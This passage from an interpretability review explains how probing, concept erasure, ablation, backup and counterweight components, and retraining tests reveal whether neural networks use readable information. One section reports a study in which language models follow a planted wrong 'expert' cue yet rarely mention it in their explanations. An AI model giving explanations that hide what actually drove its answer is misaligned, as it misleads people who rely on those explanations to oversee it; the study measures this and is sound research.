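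They used two controls. One removed the same number of random directions. The other gave the erased information back by attaching to each state a vector of 32 numbers for the correct label, and then trained these vectors and part of the output layer. If accuracy returns, the missing property is enough to account for the damage. BERT's accuracy on the intact states was 94 per cent, and the table gives its accuracy in each condition:

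| Property | Directions removed | After erasure | After random removal | With labels given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

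Probes could identify the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent for guessing, but erasing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from erasure was only 0.085. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a readable property can be unimportant to the output layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

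The result for coarse part of speech is the most convincing, because erasing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by only 4. The result also held when Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, as in its training: accuracy fell from 57.0 to 33.3 per cent, compared with 54.6 for random removal. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker. Erasing them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's states, leaving only 30, and removing random directions lowered accuracy by 82 points, compared with 87 for erasure. Giving the labels back also didn't fully restore accuracy.

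### Too many directions

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties with less destructive erasers. The first figure in each cell is BERT's accuracy after erasure, and the figure in brackets is its accuracy after the removal of equally many random directions:

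| Eraser | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

In this run, INLP had to remove 779 directions to erase grammatical relations and 765 to erase fine part of speech, and removing random directions did more damage than removing the ones INLP chose. INLP therefore gave no evidence that BERT used either property. Mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45 directions and did more damage than random removal for all three properties. Amnesic probing's original conclusion about these properties still holds, but the effects are much smaller. Erasing grammatical relations with LEACE lowered performance by about 7 points instead of more than 80.

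The smaller edits also show which words depend on the property. After LEACE erased coarse part of speech, BERT's accuracy fell by 68 points on determiners such as "the" but did not fall on nouns or verbs.

The choice of erasure method can change which layer seems to matter most. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time, then ran the later layers. With INLP, the damage peaked at layer 6, but with LEACE it stayed small up to layer 8 and peaked at layer 11.

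They also erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several larger models, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. An edit to one layer changes the states of the next, so they fitted the erasers in order, each on states that the earlier erasers had altered. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces of equal size left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser called SAL raised the loss to 3.24.

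Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that language models rely on part of speech, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret. In Pythia 6.9B, the loss after LEACE was 3.57 bits, while predicting each token from its overall frequency, ignoring context, gives a loss of 2.66 bits. A model that merely lacked part-of-speech information should not do worse than that. Some of the damage probably came from states unlike any the later layers received in training.

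### The wrong directions

Removing fewer directions does not help if they are the wrong ones. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe may rely on a correlated variable even when the target's own factor alone would give perfect accuracy.

Suppose a network uses only its shape unit to name an object's shape, and a researcher wants to erase colour. The network's states, written as (shape, colour), are (1, 1), (1, 3) and (−1, 3) for red objects and (−1, −1), (−1, −3) and (1, −3) for green objects. Many training methods find the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest points. A probe that uses only the colour unit separates red from green perfectly with a margin of 1, but a probe that weights both units equally has a margin of 1.41. These methods therefore produce the second probe, which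 has the direction (0.71, 0.71).

Projecting out this direction moves the red square at (1, 3) to (−1, 1). The network never used colour, but it now classifies the square as a circle. In an amnesic probing experiment, this error would count as evidence that the network needs colour.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that were unlikely to use the erased concept, because it had the same value in every training example. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the erased concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP reduced its accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for erasure. In two tasks with tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60 per cent.

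Stopping INLP early can make the classifier's output depend more on the concept than it did before the erasure, because the first projections mix the concept into the features that the classifier uses. Kumar and colleagues found this in a synthetic task when they stopped at the first drop in accuracy.

A random control cannot detect this error, because random directions rarely line up with the feature the network uses. Giving the colour labels back is a better check. If the erasure destroyed shape information, the labels restore accuracy only as far as colour predicts shape. LEACE would alter the shape unit in this example too, because two thirds of the red objects are squares but only one third of the green ones are. If the researcher instead fits LEACE on data in which shape and colour are independent, the class averages differ only in the colour unit, so LEACE leaves the shape unit unchanged.

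### Jiang's erasure experiment

Jiang applied INLP to the 60 small networks in which refitted probes had recovered from single-direction ablations. For each network, Jiang chose the first layer from which a probe could read the target and removed up to 100 of its 128 dimensions. The test then compared the network's relative drop in accuracy with the drop from removing equally many random directions. These are the averages over four networks of each type for parity, where chance is 0.5:

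| Network | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy | Relative drop | Drop from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Mamba | 72 | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| LSTM | 100 | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| GRU | 100 | 0.646 | 0.779 | 0.024 |

On the permutation task, the drops were between 0.85 and 0.98, compared with at most 0.04 for random directions. Single directions had seemed to matter little on these two tasks, but removing the larger subspaces reversed that result. Jiang concludes that the representations the probes read account for most of the network's performance on the task.

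The controls show that not every large erasure would have done the same damage. But the erasure rarely met Jiang's own condition for a test of necessity, that no linear probe can still read the variable. In 12 of the 15 combinations of task and architecture, at least one run reached the limit of 100 directions before probes fell to chance. The parity LSTMs lost 97 per cent of their above-chance accuracy, while new probes could still read the answer correctly 86 per cent of the time. Jiang criticised single-direction ablation for this same pattern.

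Some of these results are also unsurprising because of the choice of layer. On parity and permutations, the first readable layer was usually the last of the four, and the variable that Jiang erased is the answer the network has to give. Erasing it completely from the last layer must ruin the network's accuracy, whatever the earlier layers do. The large drops confirm that INLP can remove what a single projection leaves, but they are little evidence of how the networks compute parity.

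One parity Mamba seems to contradict this. INLP needed to remove only 23 directions to bring a new probe down to 0.514, and the network's accuracy did not fall. Jiang notes that this was the only run in the main comparison where the erasure was completed and accuracy did not drop. Since the erasure was at the last layer, information about parity must have survived in the erased state. Either the normalisation step after the layer made a nonlinear trace of parity usable, or the probe's training missed a linear readout that worked. The run is therefore evidence that a probe at chance can miss information, not that the network could do without parity.

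The bracket networks are more informative about later computation, because nesting depth was readable from the first, second or third layer. Here INLP never finished. After 100 directions, new probes still scored between 0.31 and 0.45, while a random guess among eleven depths would be right 9 per cent of the time. Because random removals of that size are destructive too, Jiang compares the networks at 32 directions:

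| Bracket network | Drop from probe directions | Drop from random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Mamba | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| LSTM | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| GRU | 0.73 | 0.14 |

The first three networks clearly depend on directions that carry information about depth. It is less certain that they depend on depth itself, because an eraser can't remove depth without also disturbing the bracket counts that determine it, and a network may use those counts for other purposes.

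Larger networks made complete erasure harder still. Jiang fine-tuned two pretrained models with 768 units per layer and removed up to 256 directions:

| Task and model | Probe before | New probe after | Relative drop | Drop from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 0.981 | 0.538 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 0.980 | 0.635 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Brackets, Pythia-160M | 0.985 | 0.420 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
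| Brackets, Mamba-130M | 0.987 | 0.492 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

Probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 runs. Jiang treats the measured drops as lower bounds on the drops that complete erasure would cause, which is reasonable if removing more directions never helps the network. The results also varied widely between runs. For Pythia on parity, the standard deviation was 0.35, half the average drop.

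### An arithmetic network that ignores its readable quotient

Erasure is not the only way to test whether a network uses a readable variable. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, instead changed what one part of a transformer could receive from another. Their ten-layer transformers received a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and had to give that digit of N in base B. The formula is

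answer = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is 15.9, which rounds down to 15, and the answer is 15. Three networks averaged 99.83 per cent accuracy on combinations of N and B that they had not met in training.

Going by the formula, a network might compute Bᴰ, then the quotient N/Bᴰ, and then the digit. Linear probes seemed to support this, but they also did well on untrained copies of the networks, sometimes nearly as well as after training. On the trained networks, probes at the token that holds D predicted Bᴰ with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect prediction. A regression on the raw values of N, B and D reached only 0.25 and 0.50.

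Blocking attention from the answer positions to the D token in all ten layers lowered accuracy to 32 per cent, so the networks needed something from that token. Blocking only layers 4 to 9 had almost no effect, which means that the answer positions got what they needed earlier. To find out what it was, Darade and Thorat ran a second input, the donor, and gave the answer positions the donor's information from the D token. Everything else came from the original input:

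| Donor differs from the original in | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N only | 100% | 0% |
| B only | 100% | 0% |
| D only | 0% | 99.84% |

A donor with a different N has a different quotient at its D token. If the answer positions had used that quotient, the answer should have changed, but it never did. The answer positions used only the digit position from the D token, although probes could read the quotient at that token almost perfectly.

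This is stronger evidence of non-use than a small drop after ablation would be. The donor's information comes from an ordinary input, and the change in D shows that the method can alter the answer. But the evidence covers only this one route. A search for the attention connections that the networks needed found that N, B and D mostly reached the answer positions separately. Darade and Thorat did not work out how those positions combine the three numbers, so the networks may still use a quotient there.

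### Cues that explanations may or may not use

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested whether a language model's explanation of an answer draws on what caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but only 0.4 to 6.4 per cent of their explanations mentioned it.

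The named option was easy to recover from the state at the last token before the answer, with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97. Eftekharizadeh projected out the direction that separated the named option from another wrong option, and measured how far this moved the model's next-word probabilities at the start of the explanation, as a fraction of the shift caused by changing the cue itself. The largest effect was 0.0028, in Llama-3.2-3B. In the other two models, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

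The effect in Llama-3.2-3B was larger than that of a random direction matched to the covariance of the states. A second control used directions fitted by the same procedure after scrambling which option each cue named. These directions reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on the cue's content. The random control alone would not have shown this.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the preset test when Eftekharizadeh replaced the cue component with its value under the other cue instead of removing it. The effect was again tiny, at 0.00047. The edit along the cue direction was also about three times as large as the edits along the scrambled directions and twelve times as large as those along the random ones, which could explain the result.

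Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these experiments did not establish that explanations use the cue. That caution is justified because the intervention removed one direction at one token in an early layer and did not try to erase every readable copy. The cue's words also stayed in the prompt, where later layers could still attend to them. This test might therefore have missed a cue that the explanation did use, whereas Darade and Thorat's test could have shown that the answer positions used the quotient.

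### Sets of latents that a model does need

Hoang and colleagues chose what to remove by looking for SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B that were active at the last token of the prompt on at least 90 per cent of a task's examples. This method did not require first training a probe for a named variable. The four tasks required the model to copy a word from an earlier sequence, choose a label from trigger words, complete rules about made-up categories, or translate a word. They searched three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 latents, and found between 4 and 78 latents per task in each type.

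The researchers then removed each set at the last token, this time adding the reconstruction error back. They tested only examples that the intact model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. The figures in brackets are averages for 20 random sets of the same size, matched by how often and how strongly their latents were active:

| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
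|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7 (98.3) | 65.1 (95.7) | 64.3 (95.8) |
| Trigger words | 76.5 (93.4) | 18.4 (93.6) | 19.9 (94.7) |
| Made-up rules | 71.3 (94.4) | 47.1 (95.7) | 17.9 (92.1) |
| Translation | 89.9 (98.7) | 72.9 (98.2) | 66.0 (97.5) |

Removing the chosen latents did more damage than removing the matched ones in all 12 combinations. The drops ranged from 4.3 points for copying with the ReLU SAE to 82.1 points for made-up rules with the Matryoshka SAE. In the TopK SAE, removing nine latents made the model fail on four out of five trigger-word examples.

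These sets are causally necessary for much of the model's performance under zero-ablation. The experiments on the arithmetic quotient and the expert's cue could not show this for those variables. But Hoang and colleagues point out that the result does not make every latent in a set necessary. It also does not identify the information that the model lost. A latent that is active on nearly every example may mostly contribute a constant, in which case the damage would come from setting that constant to zero. The matched sets make this less likely, since they contain similarly active latents. Replacing each latent with its average value would test it directly.

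## When removal does no damage: redundancy, backups and reconstruction

A network's accuracy may stay the same after an ablation because the network ignores the removed part, or because other parts cover for it.

This ambiguity affected early comparisons of probes with ablation. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) studied four image classifiers. For each class of image, they sorted every layer's units into 16 equal groups by how active the units were and how much more strongly they responded to that class than to others. They trained a linear probe on each group, then set each group to zero in turn. The best probes came from groups that responded much more strongly to the class than to other classes, or much less strongly, but removing most of these groups did little damage. The exception was the group that was both the most selective and the most active.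 In one layer of AlexNet, removing it lowered the correct class, "bookcase", by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking.

Hayne and colleagues concluded that probe results are only weakly related to what a network relies on. But they removed one group at a time, so a group whose removal did no damage may have been unused, or the other 15 groups may have carried the same information.

### Two parts that each suffice

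Suppose the shape-and-colour network has two colour units, c₁ and c₂, which both give +1 for red and −1 for green. The later layers compute the log-odds of "red" as 6(c₁ + c₂). For a red object, zero-ablation has these effects:

| Units removed | Log-odds of "red" | Probability of "red" | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0.99999 | 100% |
| c₁ | 6 | 0.998 | 100% |
| c₂ | 6 | 0.998 | 100% |
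| Both | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |

Neither unit alone is causally necessary for accuracy, but the pair is. The state h = (y, y) in Jiang's refitting example has the same structure.

Removing either unit halves the log-odds, however, so a researcher who measured them would have found both units without removing the pair. This method would fail if a later layer limited the sum c₁ + c₂ to the range from −1 to +1, because the log-odds would be 6 with both units or only one. In that case, no measurement of the output would reveal either unit in a single ablation.

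### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation have long discussed such cases. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that ablation studies rely on a counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis formalised in 1973. On this theory, an event E depends on an event C if E would happen with C but not without it.

In the standard problem case, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken it, so the breaking depends on neither throw alone. This is overdetermination, and the network with the limited sum is an example. In a second version, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later if she hadn't thrown. Philosophers call this preemption. Mueller compares it to self-repair in language models, where a backup takes over once the main component is removed.

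He argues that single ablations find the main component in such a case but miss the backup, which is true only if the backup compensates partially. When it compensates fully, removing the main component doesn't change the output, so the researcher can find that component only by measuring its direct contribution to the output.

Mueller's main remedy is to intervene in both directions. The researcher removes a part when it is active, and also activates it on inputs where it is normally inactive to check whether the behaviour appears. In the example with two colour units, switching on c₁ alone would produce "red".

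In 2024 he also noted that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Several components often push towards the same answer, but their effects usually add up, as the log-odds do in the table, so the effect of each one can be measured.

### Copies, backups and rebuilding

At least three mechanisms can hide a part's role, and each calls for a different experiment:

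| Mechanism | What happens in the intact run | What happens after the removal | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-active copies | Several parts carry the variable at once | The remaining copies carry on as before | Remove the copies together |
| Self-repair | A backup contributes little | The backup contributes more | Compare the backup's effect with and without the main part |
| Rebuilding | The variable is readable at several layers | The signal weakens at the ablated layer and returns later | Measure and ablate later layers too |

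*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) gives an example of always-active copies. One variable in its language model distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating a single unit that tracks this variable changed the model's next-word predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a unit of information. Removing the shared direction from every unit at once, by projecting it out of the layer's output, raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. This contrast shows that the variable is spread over many units, but not that a few of them would suffice, because many small additive contributions could produce the same result.

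The amount of redundancy can change during training. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) looked for the smallest group of attention heads whose removal destroys a model's ability to copy text. The group grew from one or two heads in small models and early checkpoints to three in larger, later ones. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) instead found less redundancy later in training, in two heads of Pythia-14M that help interpret ambiguous words. At training step 2,000, removing both did much more damage to the layer's representations than removing either one. By the last checkpoints, removing one of them did nearly as much damage as removing both.

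Testing every combination is possible only for small groups. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) does this for small sets of neurons. A set of ten neurons has 1,024 subsets, while the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

Removing all the supposedly unimportant parts at once takes less compute than testing different combinations, but it can miss parts that cancel each other. If one part adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, even though removing either one alone would change the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore requires the output to stay the same whichever combination of these parts the researcher removes.

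### Conditional co-ablation

A backup that affects the output only after an ablation is harder to find, because it may look exactly like an idle part in the intact network. Suppose the output is the larger of two units' activations, a = 1 and b = 0.9, and a third unit, n = 0.9, has no connection to the output. Slightly changing or removing either b or n leaves the output the same. Since b and n have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, no score based only on these quantities can separate them. Once a is removed, however, the output is 0.9, and removing b lowers it to 0, while removing n still has no effect.

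Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that such pairs exist and turn the comparison into a search method. The researcher supplies a main set S of components, and the method ranks every other component u:

1. Run the intact network and store its logits z₀, the scores it gives to each possible next word.
2. Remove S and store the logits z_S.
3. Remove only u, and compute its effect with S present, δ(u) = z₀ − z_u.
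4. Remove S and u together, and compute the effect of u with S absent, δ(u|S) = z_S − z_{S∪u}.
5. Score u by the growth in its effect, E(δ(u|S)) − E(δ(u)).

E measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact network's word probabilities and averaged over prompts. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, and E is then zero.

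The difference δ(u|S) − δ(u) is the sum of all interactions between u and members of S, including those that involve several members at once. In the example, removing a lowers the output by 0.1, removing b lowers it by 0, and removing both lowers it by 1. The interaction is the remaining 0.9, which is how much b's effect grows when a is already removed. The method measures the total interaction without testing each subset of S.

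Gong and colleagues tested the effect of removing attention heads from GPT-2 small on a name-completion task, using sentences like Li and Janson's about Mary and John. Earlier work had identified three heads that copy the correct name to the output and eight backups for them. Removing the three main heads lowered the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

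Conditional co-ablation ranked a documented backup head above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The best score based only on the intact model reached 66.5 per cent, and the best based only on the model without its main heads reached 76.7 per cent. Comparing the two models matters more than the exact formula, since the same comparison using a gradient-based score reached 93.8 per cent.

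The result also depended on which heads were in the main set. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the main set in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. When these sets replaced the main set, the method found the backups only 40 per cent of the time.

To test whether the top eight heads produce the repair, they removed the main heads and held those eight at their outputs from the intact run. The correct name's lead fell by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead. The result for random heads varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

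The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, the scores correlated positively with how much of the repair each head accounted for, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to an incomplete circuit helped more than adding random heads, but it beat a stronger baseline choice of heads in only five of the eight.

### Backups or counterweights?

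Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that a network can appear to repair itself without a dormant component becoming active. Suppose one component adds 3 to the correct answer's score and a later one always subtracts half of whatever the first adds, for a total of 1.5. Removing the first component leaves the second with nothing to subtract, so the total falls to 0. The drop is only 1.5 although the removed component contributed 3, so half of the damage seems to have been repaired, even though the second component followed the same rule before and after the ablation.

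Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. They describe its response with a straight line, E(λ) = own + γλ, where λ is the dose of the ablation and the slope γ is already present in the intact model. In four language models, 68 of the 81 downstream directions they tested followed this law. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit also followed it, and all seven were counterweights.

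The freezing experiment shows that the heads' response reduces the damage. This cannot settle the disagreement, because holding a counterweight at its usual −1.5 after removing the first component would also make the result worse. The documented backups already contributed 0.57 logits in the intact model, so they were not fully dormant. Under both explanations, the drop in performance is smaller than the removed component's normal contribution.

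Self-repair is not universal. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit used to tell living from non-living things in each of four models, then repeated the search that had found it on what was left. The second search found almost nothing that could do the task, though it could have missed a backup spread over very many connections.

### A signal that returns in later layers

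In the memorisation study, *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, a projection weakened a signal, but the signal partly returned two layers later. The signal was the gap in accuracy between two probes. One was trained to tell memorised texts from paraphrases and tested on a memorised text it had not seen. The other was trained and tested in the same way on two sets of unmemorised paraphrases, to measure how easily a probe can separate any two similar sets of texts.

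Projecting out the first probe's direction at layer 4 of Pythia-70M lowered the gap averaged over all six layers from 0.323 to 0.193. Much of the remaining gap may be unrelated to memorisation, because an untrained copy of the model had an average gap of 0.188. But the untrained copy's gap was largest at layer 1 and was gone by layer 6, so it cannot easily explain a signal that returns at layer 6 in the trained model.

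The paper concludes that later layers rebuild the signal. But some of the signal probably survived the projection. In a related experiment on layers 4 to 6, the probe's accuracy fell to chance only after four directions were removed, with a new probe fitted each time. The later layers may therefore have amplified what one projection left behind.

The projection made the words of the memorised texts only 5 to 11 per cent less probable on average. This small effect has a different explanation from the backup heads' compensation. The signal returned, so the ablation did not keep the information out of later layers, but the experiment does not show that the model uses this signal to recite the texts.

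### Testing sufficiency as well as necessity

A complementary experiment keeps only the part in question and removes everything else. In the example with two colour units, either unit alone produces the right answer, so each is sufficient but not necessary. If the network instead needed both units to answer, each would be necessary but not sufficient. An idle unit would be neither necessary nor sufficient, but a removal test alone cannot distinguish it from one of two sufficient copies.

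Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, applied both tests to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They did not set factors to zero. They fine-tuned the model's last six visual blocks on a classification task and studied the resulting changes to its weights. Reversion puts one group of weights back to its values before fine-tuning, and retention keeps that group's changes and puts back all the others. With A for accuracy,

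necessity = A(fine-tuned) − A(group reverted),

recovery = (A(only group retained) − A(original)) / (A(fine-tuned) − A(original)).

No training follows either edit, so recovery here does not mean that the model relearned anything. The table gives the results for two groups, the attention weights that determine what each head writes and the feed-forward weights. Necessity is in percentage points:

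| Task | Attention: necessity | Attention: recovery | Feed-forward: necessity | Feed-forward: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial charts | 0.0 | 81% | 1.4 | 99% |
| Flowers | 1.5 | 55% | 5.0 | 86% |
| Satellite images | 1.0 | 87% | 2.4 | 96% |
| Aircraft | 6.1 | 43% | 12.7 | 68% |
| Flowers, smaller model | 3.0 | 44% | 12.4 | 81% |

For charts, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 13.6 to 98.5 per cent. Reverting the attention changes did not lower accuracy, yet applying only those changes to the original model raised its accuracy to 82.2 per cent. Anyone who looked only at the reversion would have concluded that the attention changes did not matter. The aircraft task and the smaller model were exceptions, since their feed-forward changes were both largely sufficient and clearly needed.

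Not every subset of the changes recovers the improvement. Keeping only the changes to the normalisation layers recovered none of it, and the attention changes did better than all ten random sets of equally many weight changes in every setting. Liao and colleagues also found that reverting the attention changes always reduced the correct class's lead over its closest competitor, even for charts. As with the two colour units, a continuous measure could detect a contribution that accuracy did not show.

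The two tests can also be run on a model's internal states, example by example. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, showed vision-language models a national flag and asked for the country's capital. They kept the examples that a model got right with the flag and wrong with a plain grey image. In the necessity test, they replaced the part of the state that represents the country with its value from the grey-image run, and an example passes (N = 1) if the answer becomes wrong. In the sufficiency test, they copied the same part from the flag run into the grey-image run, and an example passes (S = 1) if the answer becomes right. The necessity, sufficiency and joint rates are the averages of N, S and N × S, respectively.

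With 35 directions for the country in Qwen3-VL-8B, the sufficiency rate was about 85 per cent but the joint rate was only 15 per cent. So in about 70 per cent of the examples, the country directions could produce the right capital but the model did not need them. The joint rate shows how often the directions are both sufficient and necessary in the same example, which the separate sufficiency and necessity rates cannot show. If both rates were 50 per cent, they could come from the same half of the examples or from opposite halves.

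Huang and Wang suggest that other components also support the original answers. A simpler possibility is that the chosen directions covered only some of the information about the country, so the replacement left enough to produce those answers. They used 25 directions per country in every model, and larger models usually have wider states, so the directions may have covered a smaller share of the information in larger models. This could help explain why the necessity rate fell with model size in all three families they tested. But a smaller share should also lower the sufficiency rate, which rose with size in two of the three families.

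### The opposite error

An intervention can also have a large effect through a part of the network that normally does nothing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network that turns a number x into three units, h = (x, 0, x), and computes the output y = 2h₂ + h₃. The output always equals x, and it comes entirely from h₃. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

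The direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0) mixes h₁ and h₂. For an input of 1 the state is (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 3 it is (3, 0, 3). Copying the second state's value along v into the first gives (2, 1, 1), so the difference in h₁ has switched on h₂, which was 0 in both states. The output becomes 3, as if v carried x.

Ablation can produce the same illusion. Projecting v out of (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1) and reduces the output to 0, although zeroing h₁ or h₂ separately does not change it.

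Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small's name-completion task. They trained a direction so that copying its value from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order would make the model prefer the wrong name. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed, where more than 100 per cent means that the preference reversed:

| What the patch copied | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
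|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Only its part that later weights can read | 14% | 128% |
| Only its part that they cannot read | 0% | 14% |

In the feed-forward layer, the learned direction had a large effect even though copying the whole layer slightly helped the model. Removing the part of the direction that cannot reach the output eliminated most of this effect, which indicates a dormant pathway. In the residual stream, most of the effect remained after the same removal.

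Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?* that other researchers dispute this interpretation, and give a more general account of why part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state, so a part can exceed the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the three-unit network, v changes the output by +2, the direction (0.71, −0.71, 0) by −2 and h₃ by +2. These effects add up to the +2 from copying everything.

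Training a direction to produce the largest possible effect when patched tends to select one whose effect is normally opposed by the rest of the state. The patch leaves out that opposition, so its effect can exceed that of copying the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that it aimed to match the whole-state effect instead of maximizing the effect, most of this excess disappeared. Copying the whole state requires no training, so it is an easy reference for any learned direction.

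## Retraining the network without the factor

Every test so far has left the network's weights fixed. These tests can show that a network fails without a factor, but not whether it would still fail if it could adapt. To find out, researchers retrain the network while keeping the factor out.

### Which weights may change

In the shapes and colours network with its colour unit held at zero, accuracy after retraining depended on which layers the researcher trained. Training a new network from scratch is a third option:

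| What the researcher trains | Question | Likely accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| The later layers only | Does the rest of the state hold enough for the task? | About 80%, from brightness |
| The whole network, starting from its trained weights | Can this network learn another way to do the task? | Up to 100%, once the early layers put colour into the brightness unit |
| A new network that never has the factor | Does learning the task require the factor? | Up to 100%, if training finds another place for colour |

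Training only a new probe doesn't change the network, so it tests none of these. If retraining the network restores accuracy by moving colour to a different unit, the network can do without the old unit but may still need to represent colour.

Retraining usually makes the damage look smaller, for a simple reason. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the trained weights of the early and later layers, and let L₀ be the loss on the task with the factor removed. Then

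L₀(θ₁, θ₂) ≥ min over later weights of L₀(θ₁, ·) ≥ min over all weights of L₀(·, ·).

The left side is the loss straight after the ablation. Each further step searches a larger set of weights that includes the previous set, so the best loss can only fall or stay the same. Performance therefore commonly drops a lot when the factor is ablated at run time, but only a little after retraining.

The opposite pattern occurs only for special reasons. A new network may fail to find a solution that the old one found with the factor's help, or the researcher may train the network on one objective and measure its performance on a different one.

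### Removing inputs and retraining

The best-known early version of this test removes parts of the input instead of an internal factor. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested methods that rank an image's pixels by their importance to a classifier. For each method, they replaced the top-ranked pixels of every training and test image with the average colour, then trained new classifiers from random weights on the altered images. They called this remove and retrain, or ROAR.

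A control experiment that removed pixels at random shows why retraining matters. A ResNet-50 trained on intact ImageNet photographs had an accuracy of 76.68 per cent. When 90 per cent of the pixels were removed, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. About five sixths of the drop arose because the old network could not handle altered images, and the rest came from missing information. When networks were retrained, several popular methods for ranking pixels by importance did no better than choosing pixels at random.

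Hooker and colleagues also built a small artificial example, which shows more than they drew from it. Each input has 16 features,

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10,

and the label is whether z is positive. The vector a is zero except in four entries, so only four features carry z. The noise η reaches all 16, and ε is separate noise in each feature. When the researchers removed the 12 uninformative features first, a fixed least-squares model quickly lost accuracy, while a retrained one lost none until the informative features started to go.

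They treat the fixed model's result as misleading because it makes useless features look important, but the fixed model does use those features. The 12 features contain the noise η without z, so least squares gives them weights that subtract the noise from the other four. Replacing them with a constant brings the noise back. A retrained model can instead cancel the noise by comparing the four informative features with one another. Both results are therefore correct, because the 12 features are causally necessary for the fixed model's accuracy but unnecessary for a model that can adapt.

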